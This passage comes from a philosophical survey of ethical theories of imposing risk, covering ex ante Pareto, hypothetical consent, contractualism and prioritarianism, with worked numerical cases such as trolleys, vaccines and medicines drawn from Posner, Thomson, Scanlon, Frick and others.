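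Even real lotteries may support less than Posner supposed. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that equal chances in advance give losers a reason to accept the result only if it could easily have gone the other way. That is true for the drawn losers in the worked scheme but not, it seems, for the hidden losers, whose undetected trait had determined their result before anyone adopted the scheme.

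Bebchuk (1980), in *The Pursuit of a Bigger Pie*, raised a different doubt. An efficient rule increases total wealth, but it need not increase each person's expected share. Suppose a small town has 900 drivers and 100 people who never drive. A negligence rule saves the drivers $90,000 in total, but it costs each non-driver $300 a year in lost protection, or $30,000 altogether. The town is $60,000 better off, so the rule is efficient. But the non-drivers can expect to lose, so nobody has compensated them in advance, let alone obtained their consent. The same people might also lose under one efficient rule after another, since richer people can pay more for the rules that suit them.

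Posner answered these critics in *The Economics of Justice* (1981). He admitted that the consent was implied, not express, but argued that nobody can poll the public on every rule of accident law. A court should therefore ask what the people affected would have agreed to if bargaining had cost nothing. Judges already do something similar when a contract does not cover some event and they have to work out what the parties would have wanted. He also thought that a rule should not have to satisfy everyone. He rested the argument mainly on judge-made rules whose benefits he expected to be spread widely.

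This is a sensible account of what judges might do, but it does not supply the missing consent. A judge who fills a gap in a contract is completing an agreement that the parties chose to make, whereas the pedestrians made no agreement at all.

Posner could have given everyone good prospects by putting people behind a veil of ignorance, as Harsanyi did, since someone who might turn out to be either a driver or a pedestrian would accept the negligence rule. But in a passage that Hammond quotes, Posner rejects this approach because it "opens the door to the claims of the nonproductive". People who do not know whether they will be able to work will want to provide for those who can't. Posner accepted that, under wealth maximisation, someone born unable to support himself would have no right to support. Hammond remarks that the principle would treat such people like old sheep that no longer produce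 enough wool. Without the veil, Posner has to rely on people's real prospects, and efficient rules make some people's prospects worse, which the worked scheme does not.

Elsewhere in the book he offers a much better protection. Hammond quotes his claim that anyone who would profit from harming others must pay them "whatever compensation they demand". People with that protection can set their own price or refuse to sell, but the injured driver had neither option.

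### Six workers and a trolley

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson appealed to advantage without relying on consent. She returned to the case in which a runaway trolley is heading for five track workers and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson considers the six workers before chance has decided their places, when each has a 5/6 chance of being among the five and a 1/6 chance of being alone on the side track.

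Suppose a trolley is going to run away. If the bystander is going to leave it alone, each of the six workers has a 5/6 chance of dying. If he is going to turn it, each has a 1/6 chance. It is therefore to the advantage of all six, including the one who will be killed, that he is going to turn it.

Presumably all six would agree to his turning the trolley if asked at that point. Thomson thinks they would, but that their agreement makes no difference. They would agree because turning it improves their chances, and that improvement is what makes it permissible to turn the trolley later. Suppose one of them would have refused because a fortune-teller had promised her a safe place on the main line. Her chance of dying would still be 5/6 if the trolley isn't turned and 1/6 if it is, and her mistake hardly seems a reason to let five people die. Someone who wanted to rest the case on consent would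 have to ask what she would have said without the false belief, and that depends only on the odds.

Thomson and Dworkin disagree about whether the workers' earlier interest in a policy of turning the trolley justifies turning it later. Once the trolley is moving, turning it no longer benefits the worker on the side track, and Dworkin would say that this worker's earlier interest is a poor argument for imposing the loss on him now. In Thomson's defence, one can say that the bystander's policy benefits the workers in the morning only if he will follow it in the afternoon. If he meant to abandon it as soon as he saw who was on the side track, each worker would have a 5/6 chance of dying.

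But the same argument also supports the surgeon. If five of six people will need organs, and each is equally likely to be the healthy one, then a surgeon who will cut up the healthy one to save the rest lowers each person's chance of dying from 5/6 to 1/6. The numbers are the same as in the trolley case, but Thomson had long held that a surgeon may not do this. So a past advantage to everyone isn't enough to justify every means of securing it. One difference is that the five on the main line would be just as safe if the side track were empty, while the surgeon's patients need the donor's body. In staged taking, the officials likewise need the holdings of the 100 people they strip. In drawn losers, the other 900 don't benefit from the misfortune of the 100.

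In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson changed her mind about the trolley case and argued that a bystander may not sacrifice the lone worker if the bystander would not choose to sacrifice his own life.

### Deep commitments

Enoch sets out the case against hypothetical consent more exactly before trying to rescue part of it. Consent is a power, and people have to exercise a power for it to have any effect. It is no help to a thirsty man that there would have been water under other conditions. Enoch then puts the thought that he finds in Thomson and others into the form of an argument:

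1. An act is permissible in virtue of the fact that the person would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the act is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

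In the worked scheme, the underlying reason is that 9.2 is more than 8, so adding that people would have agreed seems redundant.

The argument is weaker where the person would have acted on reasons that are not good in themselves. Suppose the unconscious patient belongs to a faith that forbids transfusions, and its doctrine is false. The false doctrine gives the doctors no reason to withhold blood, but her having built her life around it surely does. Her medical interests cannot explain why her hypothetical refusal matters here. It would matter much less if she would have refused because she disliked the curtains. Enoch accordingly ties the force of hypothetical consent to the depth of a person's commitments, how central they are to her and whether she endorses them.

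Enoch thinks actual consent protects both nonalienation, which is roughly living in keeping with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the say over what is properly one's own to decide. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, since a transfusion that fits everything the patient cares about does not alienate her from her commitments, but it can't serve sovereignty, because she has not decided anything. In later work, Enoch explains that actual consent matters because an autonomous life is valuable and requires control over how one's life goes.

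This defence covers only a small part of what defenders of risky schemes need. Most people who would accept the worked scheme would do so because the odds are good, not out of any deep commitment to the gamble, and Thomson's verdict seems right about them. Their hypothetical consent might still be useful evidence. Enoch draws a comparison with people who ask what Jesus would do, who need not think that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Likewise, officials who are unsure whether they have put the right numbers on people's well-being would benefit from knowing which gambles well-informed people would accept.

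For a few people it might do more. A woman who had spent her life working for the welfare of digital minds might lose her savings under the scheme and still see the loss as part of her own cause. But a farmer whose family had worked the same land for generations might find the scheme abhorrent, even though his expected well-being under it was also 9.2. Enoch's account gives him an objection that the ex ante Pareto principle leaves out, so the account may help the scheme's opponents more often than its defenders. It doesn't help with infants, who have good odds but no deep commitments yet.

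The scheme also disposes of people's property, which is clearly a matter of sovereignty. Enoch's most persuasive examples are emergencies. In one, the patient is unconscious. In another, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to find an interpreter to warn him. Officials who plan to transfer most of what 1,000 people own can ask them first. Posner could fairly say that nobody can poll the public about every rule of accident law, but this is a single, very large decision. If the officials ask and everybody agrees, they have actual consent and don't need hypothetical consent. If a woman who understands the odds says no, it is false that she would have consented. At most, a more rational version of her would have, but the officials propose to take the actual woman's property.

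## 1998 to 2013: Objections on behalf of those who end up worst off

Defenders of the worked scheme may set consent aside and, like Thomson, appeal only to each person's odds. Between 1998 and 2013, several philosophers and economists argued that relying on odds neglects what actually happens to the people who lose.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A person's complaint against an option is her own reason for rejecting it, measured by what she stands to lose. Scanlon compares complaints one to one, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. Suppose Jones is trapped under live transmission wires, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for twenty minutes. If we wait until the match ends,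 he will be in severe pain for an hour. Scanlon thinks we must interrupt the match even if hundreds of millions of people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

Scanlon had already rejected Harsanyi's way of settling such conflicts. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes a 1982 passage in which Scanlon considers a principle that a self-interested person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone. If some people, the "Losers", do extremely badly under this principle, and nobody would do nearly so badly under some other principle, Scanlon thinks the Losers seem to have a reasonable ground for complaint, even though the self-interested person would have chosen it.

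In the worked scheme, each loser falls from 8 to 2 and so has a complaint of 6, while each winner would have a complaint of only 2 if the losers blocked the scheme. Since 6 is more than 2, the losers prevail, however many winners there are. But if we measure complaints by people's prospects, nobody has a complaint against the scheme, and each of the 1,000 has a complaint of 1.2 against doing without it. A contractualist therefore has to decide whether to measure complaints before or after the draw.

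### Counting a loss before anyone knows whose it is

Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm somebody, that person's complaint counts in full, even if we do not yet know who it will be. On her view, we may discount a harm by its probability only when it is uncertain whether anyone will suffer it. The reasoning is that a loss of 6 is just as large when we do not know who will bear it.

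Under this rule, drawn losers and hidden losers both fail because 100 people are certain to lose 6 each. Shared fate passes because there is a 90% chance that nobody loses. Each person's complaint against the scheme is therefore only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is less than the complaint against rejecting it, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Elizabeth Ashford objected in 2003 that such reasoning would forbid air travel. If enough planes fly for long enough, one of them will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground. That person loses their life, whereas under a ban each traveller would lose some holidays or have a slower journey to work. If we compare their complaints one against one, the victim's is always stronger. Fried finds the same difficulty wherever socially useful activities put people at risk, and borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" to describe the result, because almost anything we might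 do has a future victim who could veto it.

Scanlon did not want this conclusion. He thought we may build new transmission towers to improve television reception, provided the builders take adequate precautions, even though some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He explained the difference by saying that failing to prevent an accident is not the same as refusing to help someone in need. Fried suspects his real reason was that we know about Jones but do not yet know which workers will get hurt.

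She also doubts that so much should depend on whether a harm is certain. In her example, a flu vaccine kills one person in a million. If doctors give it to ten million people, they should expect about ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly 1 in 22,000. In a village of 1,000 people, the chance that anybody dies is only about 0.1%. Reibetanz's rule would let us discount the death when we consider one village but, for practical purposes, not when we consider ten thousand villages, although every villager gets the same injection with the same risk. If the vaccine prevented only a few days of fever, the rule could permit each village's programme but forbid the national one.

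Ashford's objection is good, but it does not show that we should ignore losses until we know whose they are. The ban on flying follows only if we count the victim's death in full and also refuse to add up the benefits to travellers. Someone who counted the death in full could still permit flying if they allowed very many smaller benefits to outweigh it. Fried adds that Scanlon's focus on individuals does not determine when we should ask for their reasons. The same woman can give one answer when she accepts a risk beforehand and another when she learns that she is the victim. Johann Frick later defended the earlier answer on contractualist grounds.

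### One person's gamble and two people's claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, use two medical examples to argue that a gamble may be reasonable for one person even though we should not make the same trade between two people. In one, a patient has a 50% chance of a slight impairment, which would limit how far she could walk, and a 50% chance of a very severe one, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the day. She can take only one of two treatments, and must take it before anyone knows which impairment she will develop. One treatment would cure the slight impairment. The other would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up and move about with help. She thinks the treatments are equally good bets. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, a well-meaning stranger who considered her in isolation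 could reasonably be indifferent too.

Now suppose the stranger must choose one of these treatments for a whole group. Half will develop the slight impairment and half the very severe one, and they all have the same preferences as the first patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should no longer be indifferent, because curing the slight impairments would help people who are already better off at the expense of people who will be bedridden.

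In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve later gave a similar argument with numbers, on a scale where 100 is an uncommonly good life. A parent must move either to the city, which has specialist medical care, or to a suburb with open spaces and good schools. The only child, Cathy, has an even chance of staying healthy or becoming disabled. In the city she would be at 60 if healthy and 39 if disabled, and in the suburb at 70 or 30. Her expected well-being is therefore slightly higher in the suburb, at 50 rather than 49.5. If the parent chooses the suburb and Cathy turns out to be disabled, the parent can still truthfully tell her that it was the best choice for her, given what they knew.

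A parent has a healthy daughter, Ann, and a son, Ben, who is about to become disabled. Moving to the suburb rather than the city would raise Ann's well-being from 60 to 70 but lower Ben's from 39 to 30. The parent cannot tell Ben that the move was in his interest, because it never was. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city.

In the case that bears on drawn losers, a parent has two children, one of whom will become disabled, though nobody knows which. Each child expects 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so the parent can again tell each of them that the suburb was the better bet. But in the suburb one child is certain to end up at 30 instead of 39 so that the other can have 70 instead of 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent should choose the city because the children's claims conflict in this way. If both children will stay healthy or both will become disabled, as in shared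 fate, their claims do not conflict, and the parent may choose the suburb.

But one could easily agree with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about the family and still accept the worked scheme, because rejecting the scheme means giving up more to prevent a smaller loss. The parent who chooses the city gives up half a unit of expected well-being per child to spare the disabled child a loss of 9, whereas anyone who rejects the scheme gives up 1.2 units per person to spare one person in ten a loss of 6.

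Their argument also raises a question about ex ante compensation, namely whether Cathy's chance of 70 compensates her for the risk of 30. Rendall (2013), in *Priority and Desert*, notes a point made by Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, that someone whose gamble fails receives no benefit to set against the loss. If Cathy becomes disabled, she has 30 and nothing else. The parent can only answer that the decision was made for her sake, which is different from saying that she has received something in return. Posner's losing ticket holder is in the same position.

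Defenders of the priority view reject the contrast between cases with one person and cases with two. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, whether or not anybody else is better off. Porter (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) sees nothing counterintuitive in choosing the treatment for the very severe impairment even when there is only one patient and she slightly prefers the other treatment. The chance of saving her from a life in bed could be reason enough to choose it.

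Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, compares two cases from one person's point of view. In the first, one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. In the second, only Tom is involved, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. If we choose the benefit for someone at 80 and Tom turns out to be at 10, he loses the same benefit for the same reason in each case. Parfit cannot see why Tom should have a justified complaint only if Ted was involved, and concludes that in both cases we should help whoever is badly off.

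This is a serious difficulty for Otsuka and Voorhoeve, but someone could draw the opposite conclusion from it, that Tom has no justified complaint in either case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can also reply that when Ted is involved, our choice benefits Ted at Tom's expense, and that Tom may object to this even if his own odds were the same. The 2022 article *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* argues that the dispute rests on intuitions about the worse off and has nothing to do with the fact that people lead separate lives.

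Parfit is more persuasive about why a benevolent person might choose an option that lowers everyone's expected well-being. When Tom and Ted's positions are uncertain, we still know that the gamble with the higher expected value will turn out worse for one of them, and that he will be the one who is badly off. Rejecting the gamble sounds absurd because it resembles choosing what will actually be worse for everyone, but it will turn out better for him.

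### Two children and two medicines

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve turned this thought into an argument that the ex ante Pareto principle can conflict with rationality. Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. She can make only one of two medicines, and would give it to both boys. The safe one would leave each of them considerably impaired, able to read newsprint only with difficulty, at a well-being of 0.8. The risky one would leave one boy with excellent sight, at 1, and the other able to make out only basic shapes at a short distance, at 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of being the lucky one, so his expected well-being is

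½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825

Ex ante Pareto therefore favours the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against it as follows:

1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65, she should choose the safe one, because raising Bill from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more than raising Adam from 0.8 to 1.
2. If she knew that it would give Bill 1 and Adam 0.65, she should choose the safe one for the same reason.
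3. She knows that one of these two things is true.
4. When someone knows that she would rightly rank two options in the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them in that way now.
5. So Teresa should choose the safe medicine, and ex ante Pareto gives the wrong answer.

They call the fourth step the principle of full information, and it is hard to deny. For example, a commuter who would take the train whether the roads were icy or clear does not need a weather forecast to decide.

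Someone might object that if each boy had a guardian who knew no more than Teresa, both guardians would ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply with a case in which Teresa knows that Bill will get 0.65 but his guardian does not. She cannot justify the risky medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's approval, because the guardian approved only out of ignorance. Nor can she do so if she could easily have found out who would lose but did not bother. In the original case nobody can find out, but Teresa can work out that one of the guardians would object if both were fully informed, and that she would side with that guardian.

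Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume less than Harsanyi's theorem does. They require only that Teresa not choose an option she knows she would reject however things turned out, and she does not have to maximise the expected value of anything.

But the argument does need the first two steps. If Teresa were a utilitarian, she would prefer the risky medicine because it gives the boys a total of 1.65, while the safe one gives them only 1.6. She would choose it whether she knew that Bill would lose or that Adam would, so by the principle of full information she should choose it now. Under that principle, whatever we think about known victims also applies to unknown ones. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve openly assume that Teresa cares about how well-being is distributed, and people who do not share her concern have no reason to give up ex ante Pareto.

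### Fair chances, free choices and mammograms

Someone who does share it may still think that the unlucky boy's fair chance makes a difference. In step 1, Bill had no chance of full sight, but when Teresa really chooses, he has an even chance of it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider two accounts of why fair chances matter. On the first, a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism, so it adds nothing here, since Teresa is impartial anyway. On the second, an equal chance is itself a fair share of something valuable, so the unlucky boy's outcome is, as in Broome's reply to Diamond, "0.65, having had an even chance of 1".

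If fair chances matter in this further way, Teresa should ask whether two boys at 0.8 are at least as good as one boy at 1 and another at 0.65 who had the same chance as his friend. She might answer no. She would then give them the risky medicine without violating the principle of full information, because she would approve of the choice whichever boy was unlucky. This weakens the case against drawn losers, although it is doubtful that a fair draw could do much for someone who has fallen from 8 to 2. It may do even less for hidden losers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention the view that a chance contributes more to fairness when it is objective than when it merely reflects ignorance.

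Suppose instead that Adam and Bill are adults who understand the odds and ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are unsure that respect for the men's autonomy requires Teresa to agree. They point out that the men's preferences are poorly informed, so acting on those preferences may not promote the men's autonomy. They also argue that autonomy concerns choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

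The point about ownership seems right, but it does not apply to the worked scheme, where the 1,000 people risk their own holdings. If all of them asked to join, an official who refused would be interfering with what is theirs. The point about information is weaker. People have the right to invest their savings even though they cannot know which investments will do well. So the argument counts against imposing the scheme on people on the grounds that their odds are good, but much less against letting them choose it.

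Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real-life example is breast cancer screening. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of testing and follow-up modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Without routine screening, each woman had slightly better prospects, but more women would die early.

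Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor should not advise a woman to have a test that is a bad bet for her. But they think the Task Force also had a public duty to distribute health fairly. They imagine that it could pay for better equipment or training, so that fewer healthy women got false alarms and the test was no longer a bad bet. The money would come from other services that gave every woman a modest benefit. Overall, each woman's prospects would still be slightly worse than with no routine screening, so ex ante Pareto would rule the plan out. They think the Task Force might have reason to adopt it anyway, because it would prevent many early deaths.

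### When everyone gains or loses together

The principle of full information applies only when Teresa would make the same choice whatever she learned. If Adam is her only patient and the risky medicine gives him an even chance of 1 or 0.65, she would choose it if she knew it would work and the safe one if she knew it would not, so the principle gives her no guidance. The same is true if she has many patients but the medicine will either work for all of them or fail for all of them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore exempt cases of shared fate.

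Strictly, the exemption also covers some schemes that are much more like those with drawn losers. Suppose each of the 1,000 people faces an independent 10% risk of losing. About 100 will almost certainly lose, but there is a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion trillion that everybody gains. An official who knew that everybody would gain would want the scheme, so she can no longer say that she would reject it in every possible state of the world. It would be odd for so remote a possibility to exempt the scheme, so we need a rule that takes account of how probable each outcome is.

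Fleurbaey had already proposed one. For each possible outcome, he asks what level of well-being, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal distribution that people would really have. This level is the outcome's equally distributed equivalent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve illustrate it with Ann and Ben: having them at 70 and 30 might be only as good as having both at 45, although their average is 50. Fleurbaey then averages these levels over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. One version of his formula for the level is

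e = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n)

where φ is a function that rises more slowly as people become better off, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into a level of well-being. Take φ(w) = −1/w, the function in the earlier example of an official who rejected the scheme. With drawn losers, the average of −1/w is −0.14, which corresponds to everyone's having 1/0.14, or about 7.14. This is less than 8, so the rule rejects the scheme. With shared fate, everyone has 10 or everyone has 2, so no adjustment for inequality is necessary. The expected level is still 9.2, and the rule accepts the scheme.

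An official who added up −1/w and took the expected total would get −140 in both versions and reject both. Fleurbaey thinks it is hard to justify overriding everyone's prospects when no outcome involves inequality. He shows that his approach follows from a few conditions. The most important are that we should respect everyone's expected well-being if they will all end up equal, and that we should never prefer an option that we are certain will turn out worse.

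However, his rule can make our verdict depend on people the choice does not affect. Suppose that 9,000 others live elsewhere and will stay at a level of 8 whatever happens. If the 1,000 rise to 10 together, the equally distributed equivalent for all 10,000, still using −1/w, is about 8.16. If they fall to 2 together, it is about 6.15. The expected level is about 7.96, and the rule now rejects shared fate. Fleurbaey acknowledges that his approach makes it difficult to evaluate one part of a population separately, and mentions the awkward prospect of having to consider the well-being of the dead. Rendall objects to a related egalitarian view because it could make the best operation for one boy depend on whether another boy lives in a different galaxy. Shared fate therefore avoids the objection only if we may exclude unaffected people from the calculation.

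### How much priority?

How much priority we give those who end up worst off determines whether they have a decisive objection to drawn losers. The table compares four ways of counting a person's well-being, w, before adding up the results for all 1,000 people. The second column shows how much a very small gain counts for someone at 2, relative to the same gain for someone at 10.

| What we add up | Weight at 2 relative to 10 | Without the scheme | With drawn losers | Equally distributed equivalent of the scheme |
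|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 8,000 | 9,200 | 9.20 |
| √w | 2.2 | 2,828 | 2,987 | 8.92 |
| Natural logarithm of w | 5 | 2,079 | 2,142 | 8.51 |
| −1/w | 25 | −125 | −140 | 7.14 |

Square roots and logarithms both give priority to the worse off, and both favour the scheme. Only the last row rejects it. If we try the other powers of w between the logarithm and −1/w, the verdict changes when a small gain at 2 counts about ten times as much as a small gain at 10. Many people who care about the badly off would hesitate to go that far, and others would think it too little. (The weights also depend on where we put zero on the scale of well-being, which is itself open to dispute.)

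The choice between the medicines is closer than Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's confident verdict might suggest. If Teresa added logarithms, she would choose the risky medicine, because adding logarithms amounts to comparing products, and 1 × 0.65 = 0.65 is slightly more than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If she added −1/w instead, she would narrowly favour the safe medicine, which gives −2.5 against about −2.54 for the risky one.

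The number of losers also matters, unless we consider only the largest complaint. With −1/w, the scheme would become acceptable if it had 62 losers instead of 100. Someone who considered only the largest complaint would reject it even if just one person lost, because that person would lose 6 and nobody else could gain more than 2.

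## 2012 to 2015: Frick's case for doing what is best for each person in advance

Letting the largest eventual loss decide would rule out much more than the worked scheme, including, as Ashford pointed out, all flights. Between 2012 and 2015 the philosophers Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick argued that contractualists can avoid this result. They kept Scanlon's practice of comparing complaints one to one, but measured each complaint by the person's prospects at the time of the decision.

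On this view, known as ex ante contractualism, a person's complaint against a risk is the complaint she would have against suffering the harm for certain, discounted by the probability that she will suffer it. Reibetanz's rule allowed this discount only in shared fate, where each person's complaint of 0.6 against the worked scheme was smaller than her complaint of 1.8 against doing without it. Ex ante contractualists also apply the discount to drawn losers and hidden losers, so the scheme passes in those cases too, without adding one person's gains to another's. If officials knew that the 100 oldest people would lose, each of the 100 would have an undiscounted complaint of 6, and the scheme would fail.

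### Permitting ordinary risks

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they allow objections based on what actually happens to people, they face the gridlock that Fried described. If they consider only expected outcomes, they may end up doing the same cost-benefit calculations as utilitarians. James prefers the second option and tries to show that it need not lead to utilitarianism.

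James objects that if we used actual outcomes, no precaution would ever be too burdensome. Gathering information takes time, and being careful means passing up valuable opportunities. These burdens cannot outweigh somebody's early death, but they can outweigh a very small risk of it. A driver who obeys the traffic rules might still kill someone on the way to the shops, and James thinks the risk on one trip may be too small for her to take into account. The authority that writes the rules can see the pattern over thousands of trips, so it may have to consider a risk that she can ignore.

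On James's view, officials may use a rule that adds up costs and benefits only if people generally gain from it in advance and nobody has a reasonable complaint against the risks they personally bear. The pedestrians who lost $300 a year under Posner's negligence rule could well have such a complaint, however much the drivers saved. Workers in dangerous trades may be entitled to steadily better safety standards where these are affordable, even if the work already benefits them overall. James also suggests that Scanlon could distinguish the builders of transmission towers from Jones because Jones did not voluntarily take on the risk of getting stuck in the machinery. If someone proposed a lottery for forced medical experiments, James would consider both how likely each person was to be picked and whether people's interest in controlling their own bodies rules out counting the benefits.

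Kumar (2015), in *Risking and Wronging*, starts from what it is to wrong someone. According to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, his contractualist account is that one person wrongs another by not treating her as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. On this account, wrongs and injuries can occur separately. A man who races through a village at night and hits nobody has still disregarded the villagers. A careful driver whose tyre bursts may kill one of them without having disregarded anyone. If the villagers could not reasonably reject a principle that lets people drive with due care, the careful driver gave them the care he owed them.

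The dead villager's family may still want compensation. James treats compensation as a new decision about what efforts at repair people can reasonably expect from then on. An ex ante contractualist can therefore say that a risk was permissible and leave open what should happen to the people it harmed.

### One million children

Frick gave the view its most detailed defence in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill one million children unless we vaccinate them. We can produce only one vaccine:

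- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. One child's result has no bearing on another's.
- Vaccine 3 lets 999,000 children survive unharmed but is useless for 1,000 others, whose names we know, because of a peculiarity in their genes.

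Rüger puts life in full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to each child, and Vaccine 2 is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Vaccines 2 and 3 both have an expected death toll of 1,000. Under Vaccine 2 there could in principle be no deaths, but the probability of that is less than 1 in 10^400. The table compares the vaccines in pairs and gives the strongest individual complaint against each, discounted by probability.

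| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 2 | 0.999 × 2 = 1.998 | 0.001 × 8 = 0.008 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 3 | 2 | 8 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3 | 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 | Vaccine 2 | Probably indifferent |

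Frick thinks the last row is a strong objection to the ex post view. Under Vaccine 3, the 1,000 children with the wrong genes have no chance of surviving, whereas Vaccine 2 gives them the same high chance as everyone else. A contractualist who looks only at the worst outcome has no reason to prefer either vaccine, because someone dies under both.

Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and there being someone we know will die. The organiser of a large raffle knows that somebody will win the car, but there is nobody she knows will win it. Likewise, with Vaccine 2 we can be practically certain that some child will die, but there is no particular child we know the vaccine will fail. Reibetanz treated the first kind of knowledge as decisive. For Frick, a complaint has to belong to a particular person, and in advance no particular child can complain of anything worse than a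 0.1% chance of death.

### From one child to a million

Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 begins with a case in which Ann is the only child with the virus and we must choose between the first two vaccines.

1. We should give Ann Vaccine 2, because it is better for her in expectation and nobody else's interests are at stake.
2. The choice for a million children is made up of a million such gambles, with the same odds and the same possible results.
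3. Vaccine 2 is therefore in the best interest of each child, given what we know.
4. If we choose it, we can tell every child, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest."
5. If we choose Vaccine 1, we cannot say this to any of them.
6. So only Vaccine 2 is justifiable to each, and we should choose it.

If the argument is sound, contractualists have their own reason to accept the ex ante Pareto principle. They need not follow Harsanyi in maximising a total, since they care only that the policy is the best bet for each person taken separately. They also do not need hypothetical consent, since the justification in step 4 appeals only to a child's interests. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive", though he goes on to reject it.

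Frick's case is appealing partly because it is hard to say when Vaccine 2 would stop being the right choice. Suppose a doctor treats the children one at a time. If Frick's opening step is correct, Vaccine 2 is surely right for the first child, and treating her doesn't change the second child's prospects. After 693 children, it is more likely than not that at least one will die, and by the end it is practically certain. Someone who favours Vaccine 1 for the whole million has to explain when the doctor should have switched, or why one decision about everybody differs from a million decisions that produce the same result.

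The values in the example make the argument look safer than it is. On a scale that tracks which gambles are in someone's interest, valuing life with a paralysed leg at 8 means that a sensible person would accept nearly a 20% chance of death to avoid the paralysis. Vaccine 2 would then remain the better bet for each child even if it killed 190,000 of them, and few parents would take those odds. But the case for Vaccine 2 does not depend on so low a value. It still comes out ahead at 9.9, which corresponds to accepting a 1% risk of death, and loses only above 9.99. It is more troubling that the total number of deaths never enters the calculation, so for a given risk to each child, the argument is equally strong whether we expect one death or a million.

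Prioritarians can reject the first step. Someone who agrees with Porter about treating a single patient might give Ann Vaccine 1 to make sure she lives. This position is coherent, but it means choosing what is worse for Ann in expectation when no one else is affected. With a gap as wide as 9.99 to 8, it is hard to see for whose sake we would do this.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve would object to the move from one child to a million, because people's claims then compete. But Frick's example supports this objection less than their own examples do. In their case of the parent with two children, one child's bad luck is the other's good luck. With Vaccine 2, each child's result is independent, so one child's death does not make anyone else safer. The survivors benefit from our choice of a vaccine that failed her, but they would have been just as well off if it had worked for her too.

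Independence strengthens the argument, but Frick does not limit his conclusion to cases that have it. He considers a vaccine that is certain to fail for children with a particular gene. A test could identify these children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may still use the vaccine, because there are justifiable limits to how much we must spend on finding out about each child's case, and given what we can learn within those limits, the vaccine is very likely to benefit each of them. Rüger reports that Frick uses "chance" throughout to mean probability relative to what people know, and denies that objective randomness makes a moral difference. His argument can therefore justify schemes with either drawn losers or hidden losers, while his separate test still applies to staged taking.

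Another limit, which Endörfer identifies, is that Frick's examples are large, one-off risks that divide into individual gambles with equal odds, whereas the routine risks that interest Endörfer do not. People who live under a flight path and never fly have a bad bet, even though frequent flyers have a better one.

### The reply to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve had argued that we should not make a choice that we know we would reject with full information. Frick answered them in *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person* (2013). Their disagreement is clearest in the case of a risky vaccine that will fail for exactly 1,000 children whom nobody can afford to identify. Frick thinks that if we knew who these children were, we should choose Vaccine 1 instead, whoever they were. Because we already know this, the principle of full information implies that we should choose Vaccine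 1 now, but Frick's argument from each child's interests supports using the risky vaccine.

(With Adam and Bill, a contractualist could resist sooner. Adam would lose 0.2 under the safe medicine and Bill only 0.15 under the risky one, so Adam has the larger complaint even when Teresa knows who will lose, unless Bill's complaint counts for more because he would be worse off.)

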